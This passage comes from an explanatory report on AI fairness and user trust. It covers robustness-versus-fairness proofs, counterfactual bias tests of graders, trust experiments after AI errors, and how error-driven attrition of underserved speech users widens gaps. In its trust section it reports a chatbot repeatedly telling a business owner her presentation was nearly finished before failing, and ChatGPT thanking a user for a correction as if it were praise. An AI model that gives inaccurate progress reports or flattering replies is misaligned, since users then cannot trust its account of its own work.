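| Unrobust but fair | More than $50,000 (wrong) | More than $50,000 (wrong) |
| Unrobust and biased | More than $50,000 (wrong) | $50,000 or less (right) |

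The "unrobust but fair" model would pass a test that checks only whether the two predictions match, even though it is wrong about both women, and the "robust but biased" model would pass a test that checks only the prediction for the first woman.

The word "robust" in this table refers only to the first woman. In both biased cases, the model is right about one woman and wrong about the other, and the cases differ only in which woman it gets wrong. Because there are two possible predictions and the right answer is the same for both women, one prediction must be wrong whenever they differ. A robustness test that included both women would therefore have caught the bias. Robustness tests miss this kind of unfairness when they leave out some of the people who will use the system.

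Some of the edits in these examples are very unnatural, such as "no capital gain manifestation" for a capital gain of zero, which shows the limits of an automated search. Li and colleagues kept a substitution only if a language inference model classified the old and new wordings as entailing each other. This filter was much stricter than the common method of comparing numerical representations of words, which treats "China" and "Guangzhou" as close. On the income data, an average of 69% of cases withstood the search with the strict filter, compared with 51% with the looser one. Part of the apparent unfairness under the looser filter probably came from edits that had changed the facts.

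### What accuracy for everyone guarantees

If a model is nearly right about all similar people, however they word their text, it must also treat them nearly alike. Li and colleagues prove this with the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third.

Let v be one person's text, v′ the text of a similar person and y the right answer for both. Write f(v + δ) for the model's output after an edit δ, and D for the distance between two outputs or between an output and the right answer. Suppose that

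D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε

for every similar person v′ and every permitted edit δ. Everyone is similar to themselves, so v′ can be v. This gives robustness within ε:

D(y, f(v + δ)) ≤ ε

For fairness, compare the outputs for the two people by way of the right answer:

D(f(v + δ), f(v′ + δ)) ≤ D(f(v + δ), y) + D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

Suppose a model marks essays out of 10 and is never more than 1 point off. If two essays both deserve a 6, it could give one a 5 and the other a 7, but their marks can't differ by more than 2 points. This holds even if the writers use different synonyms, because the 1-point limit applies under every permitted edit.

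Separate tests of robustness and fairness give a weaker guarantee. Suppose the first person's output is within ε of the right answer, and the outputs for the two people differ by at most K times the distance d between their texts. The constant K limits how quickly outputs may change as texts change. By the same rule,

D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε + K × d(v + δ, v′ + δ)

In the essay example, the first writer could get 7 instead of 6. If the fairness test allows a difference of 2 points, the second could then get 9, which is 3 points too high. Both tests would pass, although this error is larger than either tolerance.

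The theorem has two conditions that are easy to overlook. The measure D must satisfy the triangle inequality, but cross-entropy, which the paper gives as an example of D, does not. Similar people must also have the same right answer, y, and y must be fair. The proof takes y as given, so it doesn't establish this.

### When the most robust model comes last

Li and colleagues scored the four classifiers on robustness and fairness separately, then on a joint measure that requires both. The texts came from short biographies, online comments, film reviews and census records. Each score is the share of cases in which an automated search found no failure.

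| Model | Robustness | Individual fairness | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 70.4% | 97.2% | 60.5% |
| BERT | 71.3% | 97.7% | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa | 70.0% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| DistilBERT | 71.7% | 97.2% | 57.4% |

Someone who chose among the four models by robustness score would have picked DistilBERT, which came last on the joint measure. DeBERTa-v3 came first on the joint measure but third on robustness.

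The reversal reflects small differences in score. The robustness scores are within 1.7 points of each other and the joint scores within 3.1, so a different sample of texts could change the order. The three columns also come from different search methods, which may be better at finding failures in some models than in others. All four models are small classifiers that predate today's chatbots, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a current system.

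Another experiment used one search method and changed only its target. When the search tried to make the model wrong about both people, average robustness was 71.3% but fairness was 93.9%. When it targeted only the second person, robustness was 93.2% and fairness was 81.9%. Each score left out many of the failures that the other counted.

It is harder to say how much of this unfairness came from identity. Because the search could use different synonyms for each person, a model that ignored gender and race completely could still treat two people differently because one text said "discuss" and the other "chat". When Li and colleagues required the same synonyms in both texts, "robust but biased" failures fell from 18.0% to 7.9%, and "unrobust and biased" ones from 19.5% to 6.5%. The lower figures are better estimates of the effect of identity, because the higher ones also include ordinary sensitivity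 to wording.

### Bias or random variation?

When a model's answer changes after a name is changed, the difference may also be random, since many models give varying answers to the same text. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, separated the effect of the edit from random variation by comparing edited texts with repeated runs of the original. They studied software that reads transcripts of customer service calls and evaluates the employee by answering questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" These evaluations can affect the employee's pay and promotion.

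The researchers, from the company Observe.AI, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts with 30 yes-or-no questions. They changed details that should not matter, in 13 categories, including the employee's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, style of speech, and background information such as earlier reviews. They counted how often the models' answers changed. The table gives averages over all the categories for three models.

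| Model | Judgements that changed after an edit | Judgements that changed between identical runs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 0.0% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 9.0% | 1.9 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 look almost equally unfair in the first column, but most of DeepSeek-R1's changes could be random. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its judgement on a repeated transcript, so its changes must come from the edits, which involve details that should not matter. A company that tested Claude 3.5 Haiku only by repeating transcripts would miss this unfairness.

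Across all the models, changing only the employee's name to suggest a different ethnicity changed 6.0% of judgements, and changing it to suggest a different religion changed 6.3%. These figures rose to 9.7% and 9.2% when the employee also used expressions such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah". Adding notes from previous coaching sessions, which had nothing to do with identity, had the largest effect, changing 16.4% of judgements. Two employees who handled a call identically could therefore get different results because of their past reviews, which is a failure of individual fairness even if every ethnic group gets the same average score.

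Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models respond systematically to the edits and that the effects represent fairness violations. The repeated runs support the first conclusion, at least for models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. But those runs don't show that the models react to gender or ethnicity in particular, because they contain no edits. Changing the employee's gender altered 6.8% of judgements, while changing the employee's politeness altered 6.9% and changing the level of formality altered 7.1%. The models may be sensitive to any small change. Replacing one man's name with another man's would be a better control, because it changes the text without changing the gender.

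The share of changed judgements also does not show the direction of the changes. Many answers can change without one group losing overall, as with the gender swaps in the triage study, but the share could be the same if nearly all the changes favoured men.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of how often a model changed its judgements. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were both 79.5% accurate, and each changed almost 11% of its judgements. GPT-5 mini, at its low reasoning setting, was only slightly more accurate at 81.2% but changed 6.3%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

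### Does robustness training narrow the gaps?

Training can make a model more robust on average without making it equally robust for everyone. Suppose a model's accuracy on edited text rises from 70% to 90% for a large group of users and from 60% to 70% for a smaller one. Both groups get better answers, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 20.

Robustness did differ between groups in one of HELM's tests, in which models had to detect toxic comments. OPT (175B) was right on 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned White people. After the robustness edits, its accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and 24.3% on those that mentioned White people. The gap between the groups was half a point on the original text and 15.5 points on the edited text. OPT did no better than chance even on the original comments, so it is unsuitable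 for this task, but the results still show that equal accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee equal robustness.

Li and colleagues tested whether training could reduce both kinds of failure. They used their search to create difficult pairs from 1,000 biographies in the training data, added these to the training set and retrained the four classifiers, which identify a person's profession. The table gives average failure rates on new pairs from the same search.

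| Type of failure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Robust but biased | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| Unrobust but fair | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Unrobust and biased | 31.5% | 15.5% |

All three rates fell for every model, so robustness and individual fairness can improve together. The rates of the two kinds of biased result roughly halved, but the model was still wrong about both people in almost a third of the searches designed to produce that failure.

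This is encouraging, but the improvement can't be credited to robustness training alone. The added examples included pairs chosen because the model treated the two people differently, so the training targeted unfairness directly. The test pairs also came from the same search method, so the model may have learned to pass that kind of test without learning the general rule, as the BERT experiments on word overlap showed can happen. Failure rates on pairs also don't show whether the gap in the model's accuracy between ordinary biographies of men and women shrank.

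In the contact-centre study, adding fairness instructions to the prompts of eight models had modest effects. The share of changed judgements fell by 4.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.5 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, but rose by 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose changed judgements were all due to the edits.

Improving a system overall doesn't necessarily help either, as the speech recognition results for African American English showed. A more direct approach is to train for the worst group's accuracy, as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does.

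### Equal accuracy and unequal decisions

A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still treat them differently, because its mistakes may help one and harm the other. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, tested nine models on 550 statements such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". Half were originally labelled fair and half unfair. The researchers rewrote each statement in 26 ways, changing the pronoun, the gender or whether it was about one person or several, and asked the models to classify every version.

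Grok 4, the most accurate model, was right about 76.6% of the statements marked as being about women and 74.6% of those about men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet it called the statements about women fair about 9 percentage points more often. All the other models also called the statements about women fair more often, by between 2 and 14 points.

An invented example with 50 fair and 50 unfair statements shows how this can happen.

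| | Statements about women | Statements about men |
|---|---|---|
| Fair statements that the model calls fair | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unfair statements that the model calls fair | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Right answers in total | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Statements that the model calls fair | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Accuracy is 75% for both men and women, but the model accepts more of the women's claims, whether or not they are justified. If it were approving loans, it would wrongly refuse more men and grant more women loans they could not repay. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision, so a lender's fairness test has to count the two kinds of error separately.

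Some of the apparent stability in this experiment may also have come from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the statement. Mistral 7B rarely changed its answers on the fair statements, but its overall accuracy was only about 60%, so it must have called most of the unfair statements fair too.

A model can also score well on accuracy by repeating old injustices. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loan decisions, in which its officers approved 80% of qualified men but only 60% of qualified women. If the test uses those decisions as the right answers, a model that copies them exactly will score 100%. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that outputs stay close to the given answers, whether or not those answers are fair.

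Changing names and pronouns may not expose the problem. The bank's model could learn to penalise career breaks, which are more common among women, without using gender itself. Changing "he" to "she" would then have no effect, even if the model refused qualified women more often than qualified men. To find this, the bank would need to compare outcomes for real men and women, using a better measure of who was qualified than its own past decisions.

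In other cases, a fair answer depends on the person's identity. The clinical triage study excluded pregnancies from its gender swaps for this reason. The same is true when someone asks whether they qualify for a scholarship for women, or which adjustments an employer must make for a disability. A model trained to ignore all such details would look stable in a test that swapped them, but it would give some of these people the wrong answer.

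## Do errors and inconsistent answers cost a system its users' trust?

In experiments, people who see an AI system make mistakes trust it less, yet many people keep using chatbots they know to be unreliable. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because researchers measure trust in several ways.

### Four measures of trust

| Measure | What the researcher records | What else can change it |
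|---|---|---|
| Stated ratings | How far people agree that a system is reliable or competent | How people understand the words, and what they think the researcher wants |
| Money staked | A bet on an answer, or the price someone will pay to use the system | Attitude to risk and the size of the reward |
| Advice accepted | Whether people adopt the system's answer, or how far they move towards it | Confidence in their own knowledge |
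| Continued use | Return visits or messages sent | Habit, workload and the lack of an alternative |

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure accepted advice by degree:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (system's answer − first answer)

If someone first puts the chance of an event at 40%, the system estimates 80% and the person settles on 60%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the system's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

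*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that used this measure with 1,511 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI model's. Telling participants what each couple had decided increased their trust in the model, while explaining how the model worked had no robust effect. Participants' own accuracy did not improve to the same extent, partly because some revised their predictions past the model's and others went against its advice. After following advice that turned out worse than their own first guess, people trusted the model much less on later couples.

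Different measures of trust can give different results for the same person. Someone may rate a chatbot as unreliable, refuse to bet on its answers and still use it every day because checking its drafts is quicker than writing from scratch.

### Five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust through bets, partly because people's reports of their trust can differ from their behaviour. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an assistant's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

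The simulated assistant had a 70% chance of answering a normal question correctly. It showed a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so people could learn to use the percentage to judge its answers. A control group saw only normal questions. A second group saw ten normal questions, then five that the assistant answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions.

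The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged the answers correctly 89% of the time. The group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time. After the mistakes, both groups saw the same kind of question, but the group that had seen the mistakes won about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

A further experiment varied the number of confident mistakes.

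| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single mistake did not lower bets by a statistically significant amount. After five mistakes, people's ability to judge when the assistant was right had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their willingness to bet money on it had not. The damage to their judgement lasted longer in some of the other groups. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it did not measure effects after a day or a month.

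Low bets here suggest that people had stopped relying on the confidence percentage to tell right answers from wrong ones. They don't mean that people expected the assistant to be wrong. People were betting on their own judgement, so anyone sure that an answer was wrong could have staked the full 10 cents on that.

The five mistakes also combined wrong answers with misleadingly high confidence. No group saw five wrong answers in a row with suitably low confidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the errors. Two other results suggest that misleading confidence caused much of the loss of trust. The control group's assistant was wrong about 30% of the time, with low confidence, and this group still learned to bet more over time. A third group saw five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%, and its bets fell below the control group's, though by less than after the confident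 mistakes.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics with trivia and put the confident mistakes in only one of them, bets fell in both, but further in the subject with the mistakes.

### What people will pay after seeing errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used a task closer to what people now do with AI, drawing diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

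The participants could then pay to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. They bid the most they would pay, and a computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Because their bid affected whether they bought but not the price, they had a reason to bid what the tool was worth to them.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that would match the tool's success rate |
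|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows what someone would bid if they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about their average winnings. Actual bids were lower, perhaps because people disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions. Bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, although the tool's record justified a fall of 20 cents. Errors therefore made people willing to pay less, but even those who had seen the tool fail half the time would still pay to use it.

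Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But participants' stated expectations of how much AI would help them fell significantly more after easy failures, so using only the survey or only the bids would have led to different conclusions.

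### Inconsistency that users can see

Users of ordinary chatbots are rarely told that an answer was wrong, but they may notice that two answers disagree. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to the same question, in varying order. The number of answers had no significant effect on participants' trust ratings, but a study this small could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

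In interviews, one participant took disagreement between the answers as a sign that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought that varied answers made it look knowledgeable. One person said they wouldn't even check Google if the answers agreed.

Agreement between answers can mislead people. In one of the study's puzzles, Keira and Clarissa both have brothers. Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa has an elder brother. Yet in one set of ten answers, eight named Keira first, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

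*User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026) examined inconsistent style in a small study at Purdue University. In the study, 31 graduate students answered verbal reasoning questions with help from a simulated chatbot, whose replies were sometimes standard and sometimes lengthy, unstructured or ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust, with a correlation of 0.62. Neither their trust nor how much they felt they had learned was related to how many questions they got right.

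Srinivasaprasad and colleagues warn that users may abandon effective tools they don't trust, but the study didn't measure whether anyone stopped using the chatbot. The same students reported both the inconsistency and the loss of trust, so those who disliked the chatbot for another reason may have rated it poorly on both.

The clearest evidence that visible inconsistency changes behaviour comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a prepared chatbot answer that was either right or wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one answer, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million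 for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half.

People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The contradictions arose naturally in the chatbot's text and were not randomly assigned, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers with contradictory explanations.

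### Users who stay despite errors

By contrast, many of the regular users studied in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) said that chatbots had increased their agency, meaning their ability to act and to shape their own lives. The study used video diaries and long interviews at home or at work with 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the study, and most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

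One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said that trust couldn't be broken because they had never had it.

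Beacock and colleagues conclude that perceived gains in agency often outweigh errors, and that trust-based theories of chatbot use may no longer be sufficient. The interviews support the first conclusion as the participants' own explanation of their behaviour, but they can't show how much the participants would have used chatbots if errors had been rarer.

Records of actual use are more ambiguous. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the full ChatGPT histories donated by 36 students at an American university, which contain 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers sorted the messages into types and looked for patterns in later use.

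Ammari and colleagues found that students used ChatGPT less after weeks in which they received more unintended or inconsistent answers. A rise of one standard deviation in such answers corresponded to about nine fewer interactions the next week. Use was also lower after weeks in which students expressed more frustration or had to reword more of their requests. The researchers nevertheless write that breakdowns did not drive students away, because in another analysis, students who had received more unintended or inconsistent answers had much longer records of use.

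The weekly result is the more informative of the two. Every record ended when the student donated it, so the study never observed anyone giving up ChatGPT. Students who had used it for longer had more time to encounter bad answers, which could explain the link between bad answers and longer records even if each bad answer slightly discouraged them. The first analysis also used 23 variables for only 36 students, which makes its results unstable.

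Apologies from ChatGPT had the strongest positive link with use in the following week. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when a system admits a mistake and repairs it. However, the count also included empty apologies. In one 91-turn conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns but never produced working code, and the student gave up on the exchange. A student working hard on an assignment also gives ChatGPT more occasions to apologise, and may well return the next week to finish it.

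### Why errors don't always drive people away

The benefits may simply be worth the errors. Suppose a report takes an hour to write. With a chatbot, requesting and checking a draft takes 10 minutes, but one draft in five is useless and the person has to write the report alone. The average time is then

10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes

The chatbot would save time as long as at least one draft in six was useful. Someone in this position could distrust every draft and still have good reason to keep using it. This explanation fits both the interviews and the bids for the diagram tool, which fell after errors but stayed well above zero. It holds only if the person catches the bad drafts and the harm from a missed error would not greatly outweigh the time saved.

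Some people may also lack a good alternative. One woman in the interviews had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She used a chatbot as an adviser, a nutritionist and a "big sister". Beacock and colleagues observed that people with less stable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and to report larger gains. By contrast, a salesman switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a task. He would appear as a loyal user in a survey about chatbots in general, even though he had replaced ChatGPT for that task. These cases make the explanation plausible, but none of these studies compared similar people with and without alternatives.

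Users may not notice the errors. Participants in the experiments with bets and diagrams were told about every mistake, but chatbot users usually have to find mistakes themselves. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with web search and a chatbot that was right about three of them. A browser extension showed that 82 people opened a website that was not an AI tool for every question, while 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to check. Those who opened more of these websites were no more accurate, so checking did not reliably expose the errors.

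In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any of the sources they were offered. Without sources or explanations, people accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so this gap is unusual. But it shows how convincing an error can be, and people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to stop using the system because of it.

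A study of current users leaves out the people who quit. Suppose 40 people encounter a serious error while using a chatbot, and 24 of them stop using it. A researcher who later interviews only current users can find the 16 who stayed, but none of the 24 who left. Errors would seem to have driven nobody away, although 60% of the people who encountered a serious one had quit.

This limits the interview findings, because Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited people who used a chatbot every day. It probably affects the student records too, since someone who had tried ChatGPT twice and disliked it would have had little chat history to donate. A better study would follow people from their first use, record which errors they noticed and keep in touch with those who stopped using the system.

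Of the four explanations, undetected errors and selection have the strongest support, because both follow from how the studies worked or from behaviour that researchers recorded directly. The evidence for real benefits comes mostly from users' own reports. All four could be true at once, and none contradicts the finding that people trust a system less after a mistake they know about.

### When lower trust is the right response

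A loss of trust is harmful only if the system deserved the trust. Suppose someone gets 80% of questions right without help and can't tell which of a system's answers are wrong. They should accept answers from system A, described at the start of this report, because it is right 90% of the time for everyone. They would do better to ignore system B if they belong to the smaller group of its users, for whom it is right only 72% of the time. Persuading them to trust system B more would make their results worse, even if it kept them as customers.

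Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right and less likely to when it was wrong. Averaged over all the questions, trust had no clear effect on accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' study, self-contradicting explanations usefully reduced trust. People who saw them answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw consistent explanations of wrong answers.

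Trusting every answer less is a cruder response to errors than trusting only the wrong ones less. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, caution after the system's five confident mistakes made sense while its confidence percentage was misleading. Once the percentage was reliable again, people lost money because they kept betting too little. In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources helped people be more selective. When answers had no explanations, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%.

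### Why high use doesn't show that a system is reliable

People can rely on a system more for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot that used emojis and friendly language. Its prepared answers had the same content as the neutral chatbot's, but people were more likely to agree with the warm one when it was wrong.

Errors can increase use. One student in the ChatGPT records spent 141 turns in a single conversation, much of it testing whether ChatGPT could tell valid code from invalid. When ChatGPT rejected a valid variable name, the student objected, and ChatGPT thanked them as if the correction were praise. Judged only by its number of messages, the conversation would look like heavy use by a committed customer.

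## What happens when the worst-served users adapt or leave?

When a speech system often gets people's words wrong, they tend to change how they speak, and some blame themselves for the errors. Some also stop using the system, at least for a while. If its developer retrains it on data from its users, there is then less data from the group it served worst, so the gap in accuracy between groups may grow. Researchers call this "disparity amplification". Mathematical models show how it can happen, but the evidence from real products covers only parts of the process.

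### Changing speech and taking the blame

Three studies measured different parts of people's response to errors in speech technology. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African American users record their experiences for two weeks. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel et al. (2023) ran a controlled experiment with 54 Black and 54 white users. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast.

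| | Changed how they spoke | Blamed themselves | Stopped using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | Not measured |
| Wenzel et al. | Not measured | Not measured directly, but errors lowered Black participants' self-esteem | Not measured |
| Liang and Wassink | 58% in Atlanta; 71% slowed down at the other sites | Some did, but the paper gives no count | 50%, perhaps only temporarily |

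The diary study can't show how common these reactions are among African Americans, because the researchers chose people who already believed the way they spoke caused errors. Even so, most of them blamed the technology. Nine said its makers had not designed it for accents or slang, while five said they had misspoken or talked too fast. The paper's discussion suggests that African Americans attribute errors to their race "rather than the system", but this doesn't fit these counts.

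In the experiment, participants made 14 requests to a simulated voice assistant over a video call, and a researcher played prepared replies in a synthetic voice. Half of the participants, chosen at random, heard five wrong replies (35.7%), and the other half heard one (7.1%). For example, when someone asked for a 30-second timer, the error-prone assistant started one for 13 seconds. The higher error rate was close to the word error rate that an earlier study found for Black speakers.

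Black participants gave the assistant an average rating of 5.30 when it made one error and 4.46 when it made five. White participants' ratings were 4.77 and 5.06, a difference that was not statistically significant. More errors also made Black participants more self-conscious and lowered their mood and self-esteem. White participants' self-esteem appeared to fall too, but by significantly less.

Both groups heard the same errors, so unequal accuracy can't explain the difference. Wenzel et al. argue that being misunderstood reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, as being misunderstood by a person can. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it against others. It also measured reactions only immediately after one short session.

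People can know that a system works badly for their dialect and still blame themselves. Participants in Liang and Wassink's survey often said that nobody had designed the technology for people like them, yet one from Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Another, from the Gulf Coast, described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

Other people may also blame users for a system's errors. For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 multicultural users who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. One man's grandmother used Siri to phone her family, but it kept calling the wrong people. Her relatives told her she was saying the commands incorrectly, then found out on a visit that she had been saying them correctly. They replaced her iPhone with a simpler phone.

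Users' adaptations can also hide the problem from a system's developer. The Acoustical Society of America's *Machine Listening* (2024) describes a study in which speakers of African American English (AAE) adjusted the rate and pitch of their speech for voice technology. If a company trains its next model on such recordings, its data will include AAE speakers but less of their ordinary speech. The error rate may look acceptable only because users are making the extra effort to change how they speak.

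### Do people leave?

The survey has the closest thing to a count of users who leave. When Liang and Wassink asked how people deal with recognition problems, 107 of the 215 ticked "I just stop using it". The share ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where only 25 people took part, most of them Native American.

The paper describes these answers as complete discontinuation, but someone could tick the same box after giving up on a single request. All the participants said they regularly used voice technology, so the survey left out anyone who had abandoned it entirely. It also had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, who may also give up when a device misunderstands them.

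Many participants still wanted the technology to work. About 76% were willing to provide voice samples to improve it, and 63% would pay for a service that recognised more dialects. But Liang and Wassink also cite a 2022 study in which about 76% of people who found the effort and concerns of using voice assistants excessive would never return to them.

People can also give up one use of a product while keeping the rest. In Wenzel and Kaufman's interviews, one man went back to a paper journal after Google Assistant entered meetings incorrectly in his calendar and he missed some of them. Another preferred Google Assistant to Siri but felt tied to Siri because he had an iPhone. A count of active users could include both men.

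Equal retention therefore doesn't prove equal treatment. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from people's responses to repeated AI loan decisions. It warns that when applicants can improve their qualifications and reapply, equal engagement across groups should not be taken as a sign that the model is fair. It adds that perceived fairness may matter more where people can switch to a competitor.

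### How departures change the user base

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens if higher error does drive people away. They begin with representation disparity, like that of system B at the start of this report, and follow it over repeated rounds of use and retraining. For each group k, the expected number of users in the next round is

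λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in group k in round t, Rₖ is the group's current average error and bₖ is the number of new arrivals. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as error rises. A group's share of all users is its λ divided by the total number of users.

The user base can become unequal even if the model never changes. Suppose two groups each start with 1,000 users and gain 100 new ones every round. The system makes errors on 5% of the first group's requests and 20% of the second's, and each group loses the same percentage of its users every round. A group's size levels off when departures equal arrivals, at 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 users for the first and 100 / 0.20 = 500 for the second.

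| Round | First group | Second group | Second group's share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1,226 | 664 | 35% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 1,401 | 554 | 28% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 1,642 | 506 | 24% | 8.5% |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 500 | 20% | 8.0% |

The groups settle at 4 to 1, so the second group falls from half of all users to a fifth. Average error drops from 12.5% to 8%, although the system is no better for anybody. A company that tracked only this average would see what looked like steady improvement.

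*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a speech recognition product receives new data only from native speakers once non-native speakers stop using it. Its records then contain few of the failures that would reveal how poorly it works for non-native speakers.

The model uses the same function ν for every group, which may be unrealistic given how differently Black and white participants reacted to identical errors. Suppose a system has a 10% error rate for both groups, but the errors drive away 5% of one group and 20% of the other each round. If both groups gain the same number of new users each round, their sizes will again settle at a ratio of 4 to 1. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) argues more generally that a fairness rule can worsen the imbalance if it equalises something other than what makes people stay.

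### Retraining on the users who remain

Retraining can turn a fair starting point into an unfair one. Hashimoto and colleagues show this with a model that must give every user the same number, θ. The ideal answer is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and a user's error is the squared distance between θ and their ideal answer. Standard training (ERM) minimises the average error by setting θ to the average of all users' ideal answers.

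With equal groups, θ is 0 and both groups have an error of 1. Suppose the share of users who stay each round is ν(R) = e^(−R), where R is their group's error, so 37% of each group stays. If 100 new users join each group every round, both groups will remain at about 158 users.

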